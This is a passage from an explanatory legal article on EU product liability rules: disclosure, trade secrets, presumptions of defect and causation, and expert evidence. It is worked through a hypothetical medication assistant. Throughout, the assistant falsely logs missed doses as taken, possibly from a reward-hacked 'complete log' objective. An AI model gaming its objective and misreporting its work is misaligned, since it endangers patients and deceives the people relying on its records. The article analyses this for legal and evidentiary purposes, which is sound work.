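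Her simplest solution is to sue the supplier as well, because Article 9 then applies to it directly. She would need a plausible claim that the model was defective when the supplier provided it or became so within the supplier's responsibility. That will be difficult if the fault appears to come entirely from the manufacturer's scoring of the log. If she has to sue an importer instead of a foreign supplier, the importer is unlikely to have any training records.

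If the supplier is not a party to the case, national law applies. The German bill gives claimants no right to disclosure from third parties. Wagner thinks a right to disclosure from the product safety authorities would have been an obvious addition, since manufacturers have to report safety problems to them, but doubts that the directive allows Germany to create one. Recital 43 suggests that it does, because it expressly lists disclosure from third parties among the matters that the directive does not regulate.

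Old versions are a bigger problem. Article 9 contains no duty to preserve evidence, and a company that updates its assistant every month may have replaced the relevant model a dozen times before the case begins. Keeping each version costs little, since a model with ten billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. But to recreate the assistant as it was that evening, an expert also needs the system prompt, the stored memory of the household, the sensor software and the code that connects them. If any of these is missing, the manufacturer can say that the expert tested a different product. The patient's lawyer should therefore ask the company in writing, as soon as possible after the seizure, to keep all of them, and should check whether national law allows a court to secure evidence before trial.

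American courts have already ordered an AI company to preserve data and hand it over. In copyright cases that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI in New York, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to keep new logs ended in September. Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search them itself and produce only those that concerned the publishers' works, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026.

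These rulings concern copyright, so they do not show what a court would order to find out why a model behaved as it did. In an injury case from December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions and that OpenAI has refused to provide the full conversations. These are the estate's allegations, not a court's findings about what OpenAI kept or withheld.

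The New York orders are still a useful comparison for the patient's request for logs from other homes. Those logs contain other people's medical information, and Article 9(4) requires the court to consider the interests of third parties. Removing names and taking a sample would address much of the privacy concern. It would also preserve the evidence she needs, because users' names don't affect whether an entry is false.

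### Trade secrets and legal advice

A manufacturer cannot refuse disclosure merely by calling something a trade secret. Article 9(4) makes secrecy one of the interests the court weighs, and Article 9(5) requires Member States to let judges protect secret information during and after the case. Under recital 45, the available measures must at least include limiting who can see documents or attend hearings, or providing only redacted versions.

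The German bill applies the country's existing trade secrets law. A judge can classify information as confidential if it may be a trade secret, without first deciding whether it is one. Everyone in the case then has to keep it secret, even after the case ends, and the judge can penalise anyone who does not. The judge can also restrict access to a few reliable people, who must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers.

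Wagner considers this inadequate and wants a true *in camera* procedure, in which only the court and neutral people such as experts see the secret material. He argues that the EU's trade secrets directive guarantees one person from each party access only in lawsuits about the misuse of trade secrets, so Germany would be free to exclude the claimant in a product liability case. The DIHK also wants stronger safeguards. Jones Day is similarly concerned that under the Dutch bill, existing protections for trade secrets and legal privilege do not apply automatically or may be too weak.

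The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a related conflict in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The assessment company said a trade secret prevented it from explaining a credit score. The judges held that a company that claims this must give the allegedly secret information to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person scored may see. They also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because EU law requires the interests to be balanced case by case.

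That ruling supports the patient if the manufacturer tries to keep its weights or training records even from the judge. It gives less support to Wagner's proposal, because letting a judge look at material to decide what the other side may see is different from deciding the whole case on material the other side never sees. If a neutral expert tested the model in secret and reported no unintended objective, the patient could not know whether the expert had tried the situations that matter. In a case like hers, it would be better to let her own expert write the test plan and see every input and output, while the weights stayed with the manufacturer or the neutral expert. The test results would reveal little about how to build the model.

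Legal privilege, which protects confidential communication between clients and lawyers, can also limit disclosure. Recital 42 names it as something courts should protect, but its scope depends on national law, and Wagner wants German legislation to regulate it. If the manufacturer's lawyers ask its engineers, a week after the seizure, to find out whether the model makes false entries, the company will say that the resulting report is legal advice or preparation for trial. It would have a much weaker argument for withholding tests the same engineers ran before launch, and sending a copy of those to a lawyer should not make them privileged. The patient may never see the report, but her expert can repeat the tests behind it if he or she has access to the model.

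### When the manufacturer does not deliver

Under Article 10(2)(a), a court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9(1) requires. The presumption is meant to encourage defendants to comply (Recital 46). In the German bill, it applies only when the defendant disobeys a court order, so ignoring a letter from the patient's lawyer would not trigger it.

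If a court orders a manufacturer to give the expert access to the model and the manufacturer refuses outright, the judge must presume a defect. The patient still has to prove her injury and that the defect caused it. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption under Article 10(5), but a judge would have good reason to distrust its own tests of a model that it lets nobody else examine.

The company could still rationally refuse to disclose. If the claim is worth €60,000 and the company thinks a leak of its weights would cost it millions, it may prefer to pay. The patient would be compensated for her seizure, but the court would never learn whether the model pursued a complete log as an objective, and the next patient would have to start again without that evidence.

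Partial refusals will probably be more common than total ones. A manufacturer might hand over the logs and the scoring rule but hold back one unfavourable test report. Article 10(2)(a) does not require a total refusal, so withholding a single important document could be enough for a defect to be presumed. Presuming a defect because one minor email was missing would be harsh, so judges will have to decide how much the missing evidence matters.

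A second manufacturer says that it never kept the relevant version or the sensor readings. If that is true, the evidence is not at its disposal and it has not failed to disclose anything, at least on the natural reading of Article 9. This creates an unwelcome incentive to keep less, although a company without sensor readings also loses the best evidence for its own account of the sensor. If the law required the product to keep such logs, their absence can still lead to a presumption of defect, as a breach of safety rules. If the manufacturer deleted the data after the patient sued, a court might treat that as a failure to disclose, and national rules on destroying evidence may add penalties.

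A third manufacturer complies fully, providing the weights, two terabytes of logs and every training record, but the patient's expert cannot make sense of them. If the trouble is poor organisation, the court can order the company under Article 9(6) to present the evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, provided that the cost and effort are proportionate. Such an order could clearly cover unlabelled columns and missing file descriptions, and a company that ignored it would risk the presumption.

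But perhaps nobody, including the manufacturer's own engineers, can explain why these weights produce this behaviour. Article 9(6) concerns how a party presents its evidence and does not require it to discover an explanation that nobody has. The manufacturer has then disclosed what it had, so the patient cannot rely on Article 10(2)(a). She would have to use Article 10(4), which is for claimants who still face excessive difficulties after disclosure.

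## When a court must presume a defect or a causal link

If the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence, the court must presume what the patient would otherwise have to prove. Other presumptions can apply even if the manufacturer has disclosed all its evidence. Under each of these, the patient proves one fact, and the court infers a defect or a causal link from it unless the manufacturer disproves the inference. A presumption could therefore decide her case without anyone establishing what objective the model was pursuing.

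### Breach of a mandatory safety rule

Under Article 10(2)(b) of the EU directive, a court must presume that the assistant was defective if the patient shows that it did not comply with a mandatory safety requirement in EU or national law. The requirement must be intended to protect against the risk of the damage she suffered. The presumption covers only the defect, so she still has to link the defect to her seizure.

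The natural place to look for such requirements is the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems and cover matters such as risk management, accuracy and the automatic recording of events. They would suit the patient well. Recital 37 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lists unpredictable model behaviour and poor accuracy among the risks that these rules address. But the same regulation postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. The main duties now start on these dates:

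| AI Act rules | Apply from | Use to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025, with new bans on sexual content from 2 December 2026 | Probably none. The nearest ban concerns harmful manipulation and deception, which hardly describes a false log entry |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Little. They bind the model's supplier and, for most models, concern documentation and copyright |
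| Transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, with extra time until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of older systems | None. They do not protect anyone against a missed dose |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | Probably none, because the assistant does not have such a use |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Potentially great, but too late for an assistant launched in 2027 |

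Even someone who buys the same assistant in 2030 may be unable to rely on the high-risk rules. Under recital 39 of the amending regulation, a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the rules start can keep selling that type and model without complying with them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Replacing the whole AI model would seem to be a significant change, but a series of small monthly updates might not be.

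Suppose instead that the assistant is a medical device that an outside body had to assess, and that the manufacturer launched it in September 2028. The manufacturer might still deny that the AI inside it is high-risk, citing recital 7 of the amending regulation, under which a system intended solely for user assistance or convenience has no safety function. The patient could reply that people buy the assistant to avoid missing doses, which is more than a convenience. The amended definition of a safety component also covers parts whose failure endangers health, whatever their purpose.

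If she won that argument, she would need to prove only a breach. For example, the manufacturer might never have examined the risk that a user refuses a tablet, although the risk management rules required it to. The court would then presume a defect, even if nobody had shown what the model does when a user refuses.

Recital 46 of the European Union's directive extends this presumption to products that lack a legally required means of logging their own operation. The manufacturer might argue that Article 10(2)(b) covers only rules that prevent the injury itself, since a missing log does not directly injure anyone. But logs contribute to safety because they let a company notice and correct dangerous behaviour before more people are hurt. Without them, an injured person also has little chance of finding out what the product did.

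The patient's assistant keeps a dose log, but a list of doses marked as taken is not a record of how the software operated. If the law required the assistant to record its sensor readings and the model's actions, and it had no means of doing so, the dose log would not protect the manufacturer from the presumption. The outcome is less clear if the assistant had the means to keep proper records but filled them with false entries, because the recital covers only products without those means.

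In 2027 the patient would have to rely on older safety law. Recital 46 names Regulation (EU) 2023/988, which covers consumer products in general, and medical devices have their own regulation. A specific requirement would help her more than a general duty to sell only safe products, because proving that the manufacturer breached the general duty would take much the same evidence as proving the defect directly. If a rule required an alarm to sound whenever a tablet stayed in the compartment for an hour, she would only have to show that no alarm sounded.

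Breaking a voluntary code does not trigger the presumption. The European Commission presents its code of practice for general-purpose models as a practical way to comply with the AI Act. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, explains that only harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU has officially recognised, give companies a presumption of conformity. This presumption differs from those in Article 10 and favours the manufacturer, because the law assumes that a company following the standard meets the corresponding legal requirement. By October 2026 only one such standard for the AI Act had appeared, on quality management.

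If the model's supplier signed the code and then skipped a test it had promised to run, the patient could use this as evidence that the supplier had breached the legal duty behind the promise. She would still have to prove the breach, and that the duty was a safety requirement of the right kind.

### An obvious malfunction

Under Article 10(2)(c), a court must presume a defect if the patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. The example in recital 46 is a glass bottle that explodes. Nobody needs to find out whether the glass was too thin or had a hidden crack, because the legislators thought it unnecessarily burdensome to make a claimant prove a defect whose existence is undisputed.

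Unlike an explosion, the assistant's failure was easy to miss. It recorded a dose and went silent, exactly as it does when a patient takes her tablet. If "obvious" means that someone in the room would have noticed, this presumption does not help her. But the reasoning in the recital depends on whether anyone can seriously dispute the defect, so a court could ask how the malfunction looks once the facts are known. The error is then plain, because the compartment is full and the log records the dose as taken. Even the manufacturer admits that the entry was false, and the sensor it blames is part of the product.

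The manufacturer would answer that it has admitted an error but not a defect. It would argue that the public may accept a sensor that very occasionally misreads a drawer, even though nobody tolerates exploding bottles. That argument is reasonable if only one entry was false, and a court that accepted it would probably refuse the presumption. It is much less convincing if seven of the 60 entries were false.

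Objectives that arise from reward hacking will often cause this difficulty, because the failures they produce tend to look like success. If the assistant had released ten tablets at once, the patient would have had an easy case, but the manufacturer would probably have noticed that behaviour before launch.

### Damage typical of the defect

Article 10(3) requires the court to presume that a defect caused the damage if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it. Under recital 47, judges should decide what is typical primarily from similar cases.

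No court has decided a case about a dispenser that pursues a complete log. It makes more sense to judge whether products are "similar" by what they failed to do, because requiring the same hidden objective would make Article 10(3) useless for any new kind of AI behaviour. The patient can describe the defect as a failure to remind someone who has not taken her tablet. Missed doses of epilepsy medicine are a well-known cause of seizures, and the medical effect is the same whether an AI model or a broken alarm clock caused the patient to miss the dose. Recital 47 makes similar cases the primary basis but not the only one, so a judge can also use medical evidence when there are few earlier cases.

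The description should not be too general either. Almost any injury is consistent with "software that gives false information", so a court that accepted this description would presume causation in nearly every software case. A seizure would also not be typical if the proven defect were that the assistant sent its log to the wrong telephone.

Reports from other homes could help. Suppose that 12 other users with epilepsy had seizures on nights with a false entry. But people who take every tablet sometimes have seizures too, so the expert should compare the seizure rate on nights with a false entry with the rate on nights when the log was correct.

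It is also unclear whether the patient can combine presumptions. Article 10(3) applies where it "has been established" that the product is defective, and the manufacturer may argue that a presumed defect does not qualify. This is hard to accept, because a presumption lets the court proceed as if the claimant had proved the fact. If the presumptions do combine, a manufacturer that withheld its sensor readings could face both a presumed defect and a presumed causal link. But a presumption based on missing documents does not identify the defect, and the court would need to know what the defect was to judge whether a seizure was typical of it. The patient should therefore name the defect she alleges from the start.

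### When proof is too difficult

Article 10(4) is likely to matter most in disputes about AI models. A court must presume the defect, the causal link or both where, despite the disclosure of evidence:

- the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving it, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity; and
- the claimant shows that it is likely.

The reference to disclosure suggests that a patient should first request disclosure under Article 9. If she never asked for the sensor readings, she will struggle to persuade a judge that proof was excessively difficult.

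Under recital 48, a judge assessing complexity should consider the product (such as an innovative medical device), the technology (such as machine learning), the data that the claimant would have to analyse, and the causal link (such as one that depends on "the inner workings of an AI system"). The patient has to argue that her case is difficult to prove, but she does not have to prove that difficulty, or explain the system's specific characteristics or how they make causation harder to establish. Otherwise she might need an expert just to show how difficult her case is to prove. Her lawyer can also cite the European Commission's web page *AI Act*, where the Commission acknowledges that people often cannot find out why an AI system took a particular action.

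A product does not meet this condition just because it contains machine learning. Judges have to decide case by case, and the manufacturer can dispute that proof is difficult. It could use the patient's own argument that the assistant is defective whatever objective the model was pursuing. If the objective is irrelevant to the defect, not knowing the objective does not make the defect hard to prove. The patient could run the month-long test with a second dispenser.

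That reply works well when the fault is frequent and easy to reproduce, but then she hardly needs the presumption. If the assistant makes a false entry on only one in 300 evenings when the tablet stays in the drawer, a month of testing with a second dispenser would miss the fault about nine times in ten. An expert might need thousands of trials on the right version of the model to find the fault and the conditions that trigger it. Causation can be even harder to prove, because a laboratory test does not show why the model made an entry on a particular evening at home.

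National wording may make this condition easier to meet in some countries. *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, a June 2026 survey by the law firm Faegre Drinker, reported that the Swedish and Finnish drafts had dropped the word "excessive". If the final laws do the same, a Finnish court might grant a patient a presumption that a German court would refuse. It is doubtful whether Article 3 allows such a difference. The European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

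### A likely defect without a known objective

The patient has to make the defect likely, which is easier than making a particular objective likely. Suppose the judge has heard all the evidence and gives the three explanations these chances:

- 40 per cent that the model pursues a complete log;
- 30 per cent that it has no such objective but regularly mishandles one type of drawer signal;
- 30 per cent that the sensor misread the drawer once, in a way that the public would tolerate.

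The judge cannot say what the model was pursuing. But if each of the two software faults would make the assistant less safe than the public may expect, there is a 70 per cent chance that it was defective. The claimant's expert would therefore be unwise to rely solely on the unintended objective. An opinion that "the software makes false entries while the sensor is working, possibly because it pursues a complete log" is easier to support and is sufficient under Article 10(4).

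The model's opacity helps the claimant show that proof is excessively difficult, but it is not evidence of a defect, because a safe dispenser with a model of the same size would be just as hard to explain. If judges treated opacity as a sign of danger, they would presume a defect whenever a product with a large AI model was involved in an injury, and the claimant would no longer have to show that a defect was likely.

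She therefore needs evidence that is more likely if the assistant is defective than if it is not. The leftover tablets, complaints from other homes and the sensor readings could all be such evidence, and she can use them without anyone explaining the assistant's weights.

Some patients will have no such evidence. One may know of only one false entry, made by a version of the model that no longer exists, on an evening for which nobody kept the sensor readings. She faces every difficulty the legislators had in mind. Article 10(4) reduces the amount of evidence a claimant needs, but it does not help her because she has too little to show that a defect is likely.

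### Proof without scientific consensus

The leading EU case on indirect evidence under the 1985 directive is Sanofi Pasteur (C-621/15), the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (deuxième chambre)* (2017). A man in France, Mr W, received three injections of a hepatitis B vaccine between December 1998 and July 1999. His symptoms began that August, and doctors diagnosed multiple sclerosis in November 2000. He and his family sued the manufacturer in 2006, and he died in 2011. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out that the vaccine could cause the disease. The family relied on the timing of his symptoms and the absence of any personal or family history of the disease.

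French courts reached different conclusions from this evidence. A court in Nanterre found for the family. The Versailles court of appeal accepted the causal link but not the defect, and France's highest civil court set that judgment aside. The Paris court of appeal then rejected the claim altogether. It observed that the cause of multiple sclerosis is unknown, that the disease probably begins months or years before the first symptoms, and that 92 to 95 per cent of people with the disease have no family history of it.

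The Court of Justice held that a national court may find a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. Requiring conclusive proof from medical research would make it excessively difficult for many claimants to hold a manufacturer liable, and impossible for some. The judges thought three kinds of evidence might together be enough: a short interval between vaccination and illness, no personal or family history of the disease, and a significant number of reported cases after vaccination.

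The judges also required the national court to consider the manufacturer's evidence and arguments, and to find a defect only if it still appears to be the most plausible explanation. Being the best of several weak explanations is not enough, because the evidence must support the conclusion with "a sufficiently high degree of probability", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment in Case C-621/15* (2017). National legislators and courts also may not decide in advance that certain facts will always establish causation. The judges objected to this even if the manufacturer could rebut the presumption, because it might then have to disprove the claim before the trial court had looked at the manufacturer's evidence.

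In *Causal Effect Relationship in Medical Cases*, Wnukiewicz-Kozłowska and Drozdowska (2021) approve of the judgment. The principle is sound, but one of the Court's examples, the absence of a family history of the disease, is weak. If more than nine in ten people with multiple sclerosis have no family history of it, that absence does very little to distinguish a vaccine injury from an ordinary case. The patient should expect the same objection to any fact that would also be common among safe dispensers, such as the mere presence of an AI model.

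Article 10(1) of the new directive keeps the rule that the Court interpreted. The patient can therefore try to prove the defect by indirect evidence under the ordinary standard, and rely on Article 10(4) as a fallback. The ban on automatic presumptions concerned rules made by Member States, so it does not invalidate the presumptions in the directive itself. The ban should still prevent a national court from adding its own presumptions, such as a rule that any false log entry followed by an injury proves a defect.

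The manufacturer will point out that an expert can run a model thousands of times, whereas nobody could have vaccinated Mr W again to see what happened. A judge may accept timing and complaints as evidence when no decisive experiment is possible, but will probably expect more from a claimant whose expert had access to the right version of the model and did not test it.

### How likely is "likely"?

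The directive does not define "likely". According to recital 48, the usual national standard of proof often requires a high degree of probability, and insisting on it in these cases would undermine the right to compensation, so "likely" must mean less than that. It must also mean more than "plausible", the standard the patient had to meet for disclosure. Otherwise, anyone who obtained disclosure in a sufficiently complex case would automatically obtain the presumption.

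That leaves several readings:

- *More likely than not.* The judge thinks that the probability of a defect is above 50 per cent.
- *A serious possibility.* A defect is a realistic explanation, even if the judge thinks that there probably was none. The phrase "a likely cause" in recital 48 gives this some support, since an injury can have several likely causes.
- *Less than the national standard.* The claimant needs somewhat less than national law normally requires, so the threshold varies between countries.

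The consequences depend on the country. A German judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true. A patient who persuades the judge only that there is a 60 per cent chance of a defect would ordinarily lose, but she would obtain the presumption if "likely" means more likely than not. Irish civil courts already decide on the balance of probabilities, so the same evidence would prove the defect without any presumption. On this reading, Article 10(4) would add almost nothing for an Irish patient. Either of the other readings could help her if she had reached only 40 per cent. These percentages are illustrative, since judges do not usually work with them.

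A threshold that varies with national law fits badly with a directive meant to harmonise these rules. The serious-possibility reading would require judges to presume defects that they think probably do not exist, which is hard to reconcile with the legislators' stated wish in recital 48 to avoid reversing the burden of proof. A claimant is therefore safest aiming to meet the "more likely than not" standard, although that reading makes Article 10(4) nearly redundant in some countries. The legislators may have accepted this, since they wrote only that national standards "often" require a high degree of probability. The Court of Justice will probably have to settle the question.

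### Whether Article 10(4) reverses the burden of proof

In Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*, the law firm Jones Day stressed that a claimant who relies on a presumption may need to show only that a defect was "likely". The patient's case shows why manufacturers are worried. Once the presumption applies, the manufacturer has to prove that the assistant was not defective, and it faces the same complexity that made her task difficult. If its engineers cannot explain why the model makes an entry, they will find it hard to prove that the model does not make false ones.

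The legislators answer in recital 48 that manufacturers have expert knowledge and are better informed than the people they injure. The claimant must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the manufacturer can contest every element of the claim, including the alleged difficulty of proof. Under a full reversal of the burden of proof, the patient would only have to prove her injury, and the manufacturer would have to prove that its product was safe. Legal scholars use milder terms than Jones Day. *Product Liability Directive* (2024), an article in the *Journal of European Tort Law*, calls the new rules "alleviations of the burden of proof". *The New EU Product Liability Directive* treats such alleviation as a third element of product liability, alongside no-fault liability for defects and a narrow set of defences.

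How far the burden shifts depends on what "likely" means. Suppose it means more likely than not, and a national court normally requires about 90 per cent certainty. Article 10(4) then matters only for a patient whose evidence falls between those two standards, at perhaps 60 or 70 per cent, and in her case the manufacturer has to disprove the defect. A patient who reaches only 40 per cent still loses, and one who reaches 95 per cent wins without the presumption. If a serious possibility were enough, manufacturers would have to disprove the defect in many more cases, and Jones Day's title would be a fair description of the law.

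## How courts judge whether expert science is good enough

The presumptions reduce what the patient has to prove, but she still has to persuade a judge that a defect is likely. For a fault inside an AI model, she will usually need an expert. The directive contains no test for expert evidence, so national procedure determines who the expert is, how the parties can challenge the report and how much weight the judge gives it. But under EU law, as the vaccine case showed, national rules must not make it excessively difficult for injured people to obtain compensation.

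### Who chooses the expert

In Germany, the court selects and instructs the expert under the Code of Civil Procedure, although it has to accept a person on whom both parties agree. The court also states which disputed facts the expert should examine, and its wording could matter a lot to the patient. If the court asks "Does the assistant log doses as taken while a working sensor reports a full compartment?", an expert can find the answer by running the assistant many times. "Does the model pursue an unintended objective?" is much harder to answer, and the patient can win without an answer to it.

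Either party can challenge the expert on the same grounds it could use to challenge a judge, such as recent work for the manufacturer. Such challenges may be common, since many people who know how to examine large models work for companies that build them. The parties can also file written objections and question the expert at a hearing, and the court can order a new report if it finds the first inadequate.

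The patient may also hire her own expert, but a German court normally treats that expert's report as part of her argument rather than as expert evidence. The report is still useful because the judge must address any contradiction between it and the report of the court's expert.

German judges are free to decide how much weight to give evidence, including expert reports, but they must give reasons. In a 1970 ruling on a woman who claimed to be Anastasia, the last Tsar's daughter, the Federal Court of Justice described how certain a judge must be. The judge does not need absolute certainty, but must be sure enough for practical life to set doubts aside, even if some remain.

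Judges can also reject a method entirely. The same court held in 1998 that the polygraph was wholly unsuitable as evidence in criminal cases, because no one could tie particular bodily reactions to lying, and it extended that ruling to civil cases in 2003. In 1999 the court set out how psychologists should assess whether a witness's statement is credible. They must assume that the statement is untrue until that assumption no longer fits the facts. An expert on an AI model also uses outward behaviour to infer something hidden, so the rule would transfer well. The expert would assume that the sensor or an ordinary software error explains the false entries, and would report an unintended objective only if the tests ruled those explanations out.

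French judges also appoint the expert, and the expert's conclusions do not bind them. The parties are more closely involved in the work. The expert invites them to meetings, must consider their written comments, and must state in the report how he or she dealt with those comments. The patient's lawyer could therefore ask for a particular test while the expert still has access to the model. French experts may not give legal opinions, so one could report 80 false entries in 100 trials but could not call the assistant defective. A French court cannot base its decision only on a report that the patient commissioned herself, so she would need other evidence to support it.

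In Ireland, a common-law country, each side normally calls its own expert. Under court rules, the expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the party paying the fee. The patient would have more control over the tests than in Germany or France, but she would have to pay for them.

German and French courts can also appoint an expert before a lawsuit begins. In France, the applicant needs a legitimate reason to preserve or establish evidence that a future case may depend on. In Germany, a risk that evidence will disappear is one of the accepted grounds. For a product that updates every month, early appointment may be the patient's most useful procedural right, because an expert could record how her version behaves before the manufacturer replaces it. A court is less certain to order access to the weights at this stage.

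### Exclusion before trial in the United States

American judges first decide whether the jury may hear the expert at all. The leading case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which concerned claims that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
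- its known or potential error rate;
- whether standards control how people use it;
- whether the relevant scientific community widely accepts it.

Judges have discretion over how they use these factors, as Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*. Some states still apply the older *Frye* test, which requires only that the method be generally accepted in its field.

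Federal courts apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as amended in December 2023. The party offering a qualified expert must show that four things are more likely than not true: the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The amendment corrected courts that had let juries decide whether the data were sufficient and whether the expert had applied the method reliably.

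*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a product case, shows what the last condition can require. An expert examined a burst tyre for four signs of misuse. He reasoned that if fewer than two were present, a defect had caused the failure. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude him because nothing showed that this method could reliably find the cause of this tyre's failure. An expert who inferred an unintended objective simply because the sensor appeared to work would be making a similar argument.

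A German judge could hear the same tyre expert and explain in the judgment why the opinion was unconvincing. In America, excluding the expert can end the claim before trial, but exclusion isn't a dependable safeguard. Abebe and colleagues note that critics have long accused American judges of admitting unreliable forensic evidence, particularly in criminal cases.

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it leaves open how courts should treat software output offered without one. Suppose the patient's lawyer filed a printout from an automated auditing program that reads "complete-log objective detected", and called nobody to explain it. Under proposed Rule 707, the court could admit the printout only if it met the four conditions of Rule 702. The draft quoted by Law360 made an exception for "basic scientific instruments". Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports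 that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested replacing the draft's "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions".

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and took comments until 16 February 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer. The committee reviewed the proposal again on 7 May and decided not to advance it, according to its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version is more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule is needed (LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In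 AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI rulemaking project.

The delay changes little for an expert on a model's objective. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that existing American rules already require experts to show that their AI tools are reliable. He sees the gap in the rules for ordinary witnesses, such as a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

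### Measured error rates and the lesson of forensic science

American courts admitted forensic comparisons for decades before anyone had properly measured how often examiners were wrong. In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) criticised this in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. The council examined methods that compare features of two samples, such as fingerprints, bite marks and the marks a gun leaves on ammunition. It wanted examiners' error rates measured in tests where only the researchers know the right answer.

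The council distinguished two kinds of validity. A method has *foundational validity* if studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with a measured error rate. It has *validity as applied* if the examiner can use it reliably, did so in this case, and claims no more than the studies support.

The measured error rate for firearms comparison depends on how inconclusive answers are counted. In an Ames Laboratory study, 218 examiners compared cartridge cases, and in 2,178 of the comparisons the cases came from different guns. The examiners correctly said so 1,421 times, called 735 comparisons inconclusive and wrongly declared a match 22 times. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) excluded the inconclusive answers and calculated 22 errors in 1,443 decisions, or about one in 66. Allowing for chance, the true rate could have been as high as one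 in 46. Including the inconclusive answers lowers the calculated rate to one in 99.

Five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 errors. The other 213 made two, so hardly any examiner had an error rate near the average of one in 66. A court that knows only this average cannot tell whether the examiner in its own case is more like the five or the 213, and someone has to test that examiner to find out.

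PCAST also distrusted earlier studies in which every bullet had a match somewhere in the set, because examiners could pair the easy ones and work out the rest by elimination. It considered only the Ames study well designed, and concluded that firearms comparison did not yet have foundational validity. Researchers have published further studies since.

The FBI and the firearms examiners' professional association said that the council had overlooked existing studies, and the FBI also called its criteria subjective. The Attorney General, Loretta Lynch, declined to adopt its recommendations on admissibility. In 2021 the Department of Justice argued that tests of this design are not the only way to validate a method, and that no single error rate applies to every laboratory, examiner and case.

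The point about a single error rate is fair, and the five examiners support it. It is a reason to measure error under conditions closer to real casework, not to rely on experience instead. Examiners who declare a match in a criminal case rarely find out for certain whether they were right, so even 30 years of practice may teach them very little about how often they are wrong. Experts who examine commercial AI models have the same problem, because nobody can give them a list of the models' true objectives. But researchers can plant an objective in some models and not in others, then measure how often a method gives the right answer.

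### Questions for an expert on a model's objective

These questions apply whether the patient, the manufacturer or the court chose the expert.

1. *Did the expert state the claim before testing?* An expert might compare false entries across 20 conditions, such as the user's tone of voice or the time of day. If each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of showing a difference by luck, the chance of at least one such result is 64 per cent. A test plan filed with the court beforehand prevents the expert from presenting that one result as the original theory.

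2. *What are the method's detection rate and false-alarm rate?* A method that finds a hidden objective in 90 of 100 models that have one sounds impressive, but it is worthless if it also reports one in 90 of 100 models that do not. If nobody has measured these rates, the expert should say so. Confidence and long experience do not replace them.

3. *Do independent analysts agree?* In a prominent 2016 criminal case, two leading programs reached different conclusions from the same DNA sample, as Abebe and colleagues recount. Two teams could examine the patient's version and a comparison model without knowing which was which. The supplier's original model, before the manufacturer trained it to complete logs, would be a natural comparison.

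4. *Did the expert test rival explanations?* For the assistant, these include a bad sensor, lost drawer signals and a simple error by the model. As in the coin experiment, the tests should include situations in which the explanations predict different results.

5. *Did the expert examine the same version, under similar conditions?* This is PCAST's question about application. Abebe and colleagues cite more than 20 factors that affect how well DNA programs work, including the number of people in the sample and the amount of DNA. An error rate measured on chatbots in English may likewise be wrong for a medication assistant that speaks German and has months of stored conversation.

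6. *Who paid, and who controlled access?* Abebe and colleagues describe eight validation studies of the DNA program TrueAllele. The chief executive of the company that sells it was a co-author of seven, and the eighth thanked him for his guidance. That does not make the results false, but it is a good reason to want studies by people with no stake in them. An expert whom the manufacturer allowed to run only its own list of tests should tell the court.

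To address the problem of control, Abebe and colleagues propose *robust adversarial testing*, in which the opposing side chooses the inputs most relevant to the case and decides which kind of error to measure. They designed it for defendants in criminal trials, but it would also suit the patient well. Her expert could choose evenings on which a user with epilepsy puts a tablet aside, and count how often the assistant gives no second reminder. The manufacturer might prefer an average over all evenings, most of which are uneventful because users take their tablets. Reading the source code would not replace such a test. It can reveal programming mistakes, but without running the software, experts can learn little from it about how often the output is wrong.

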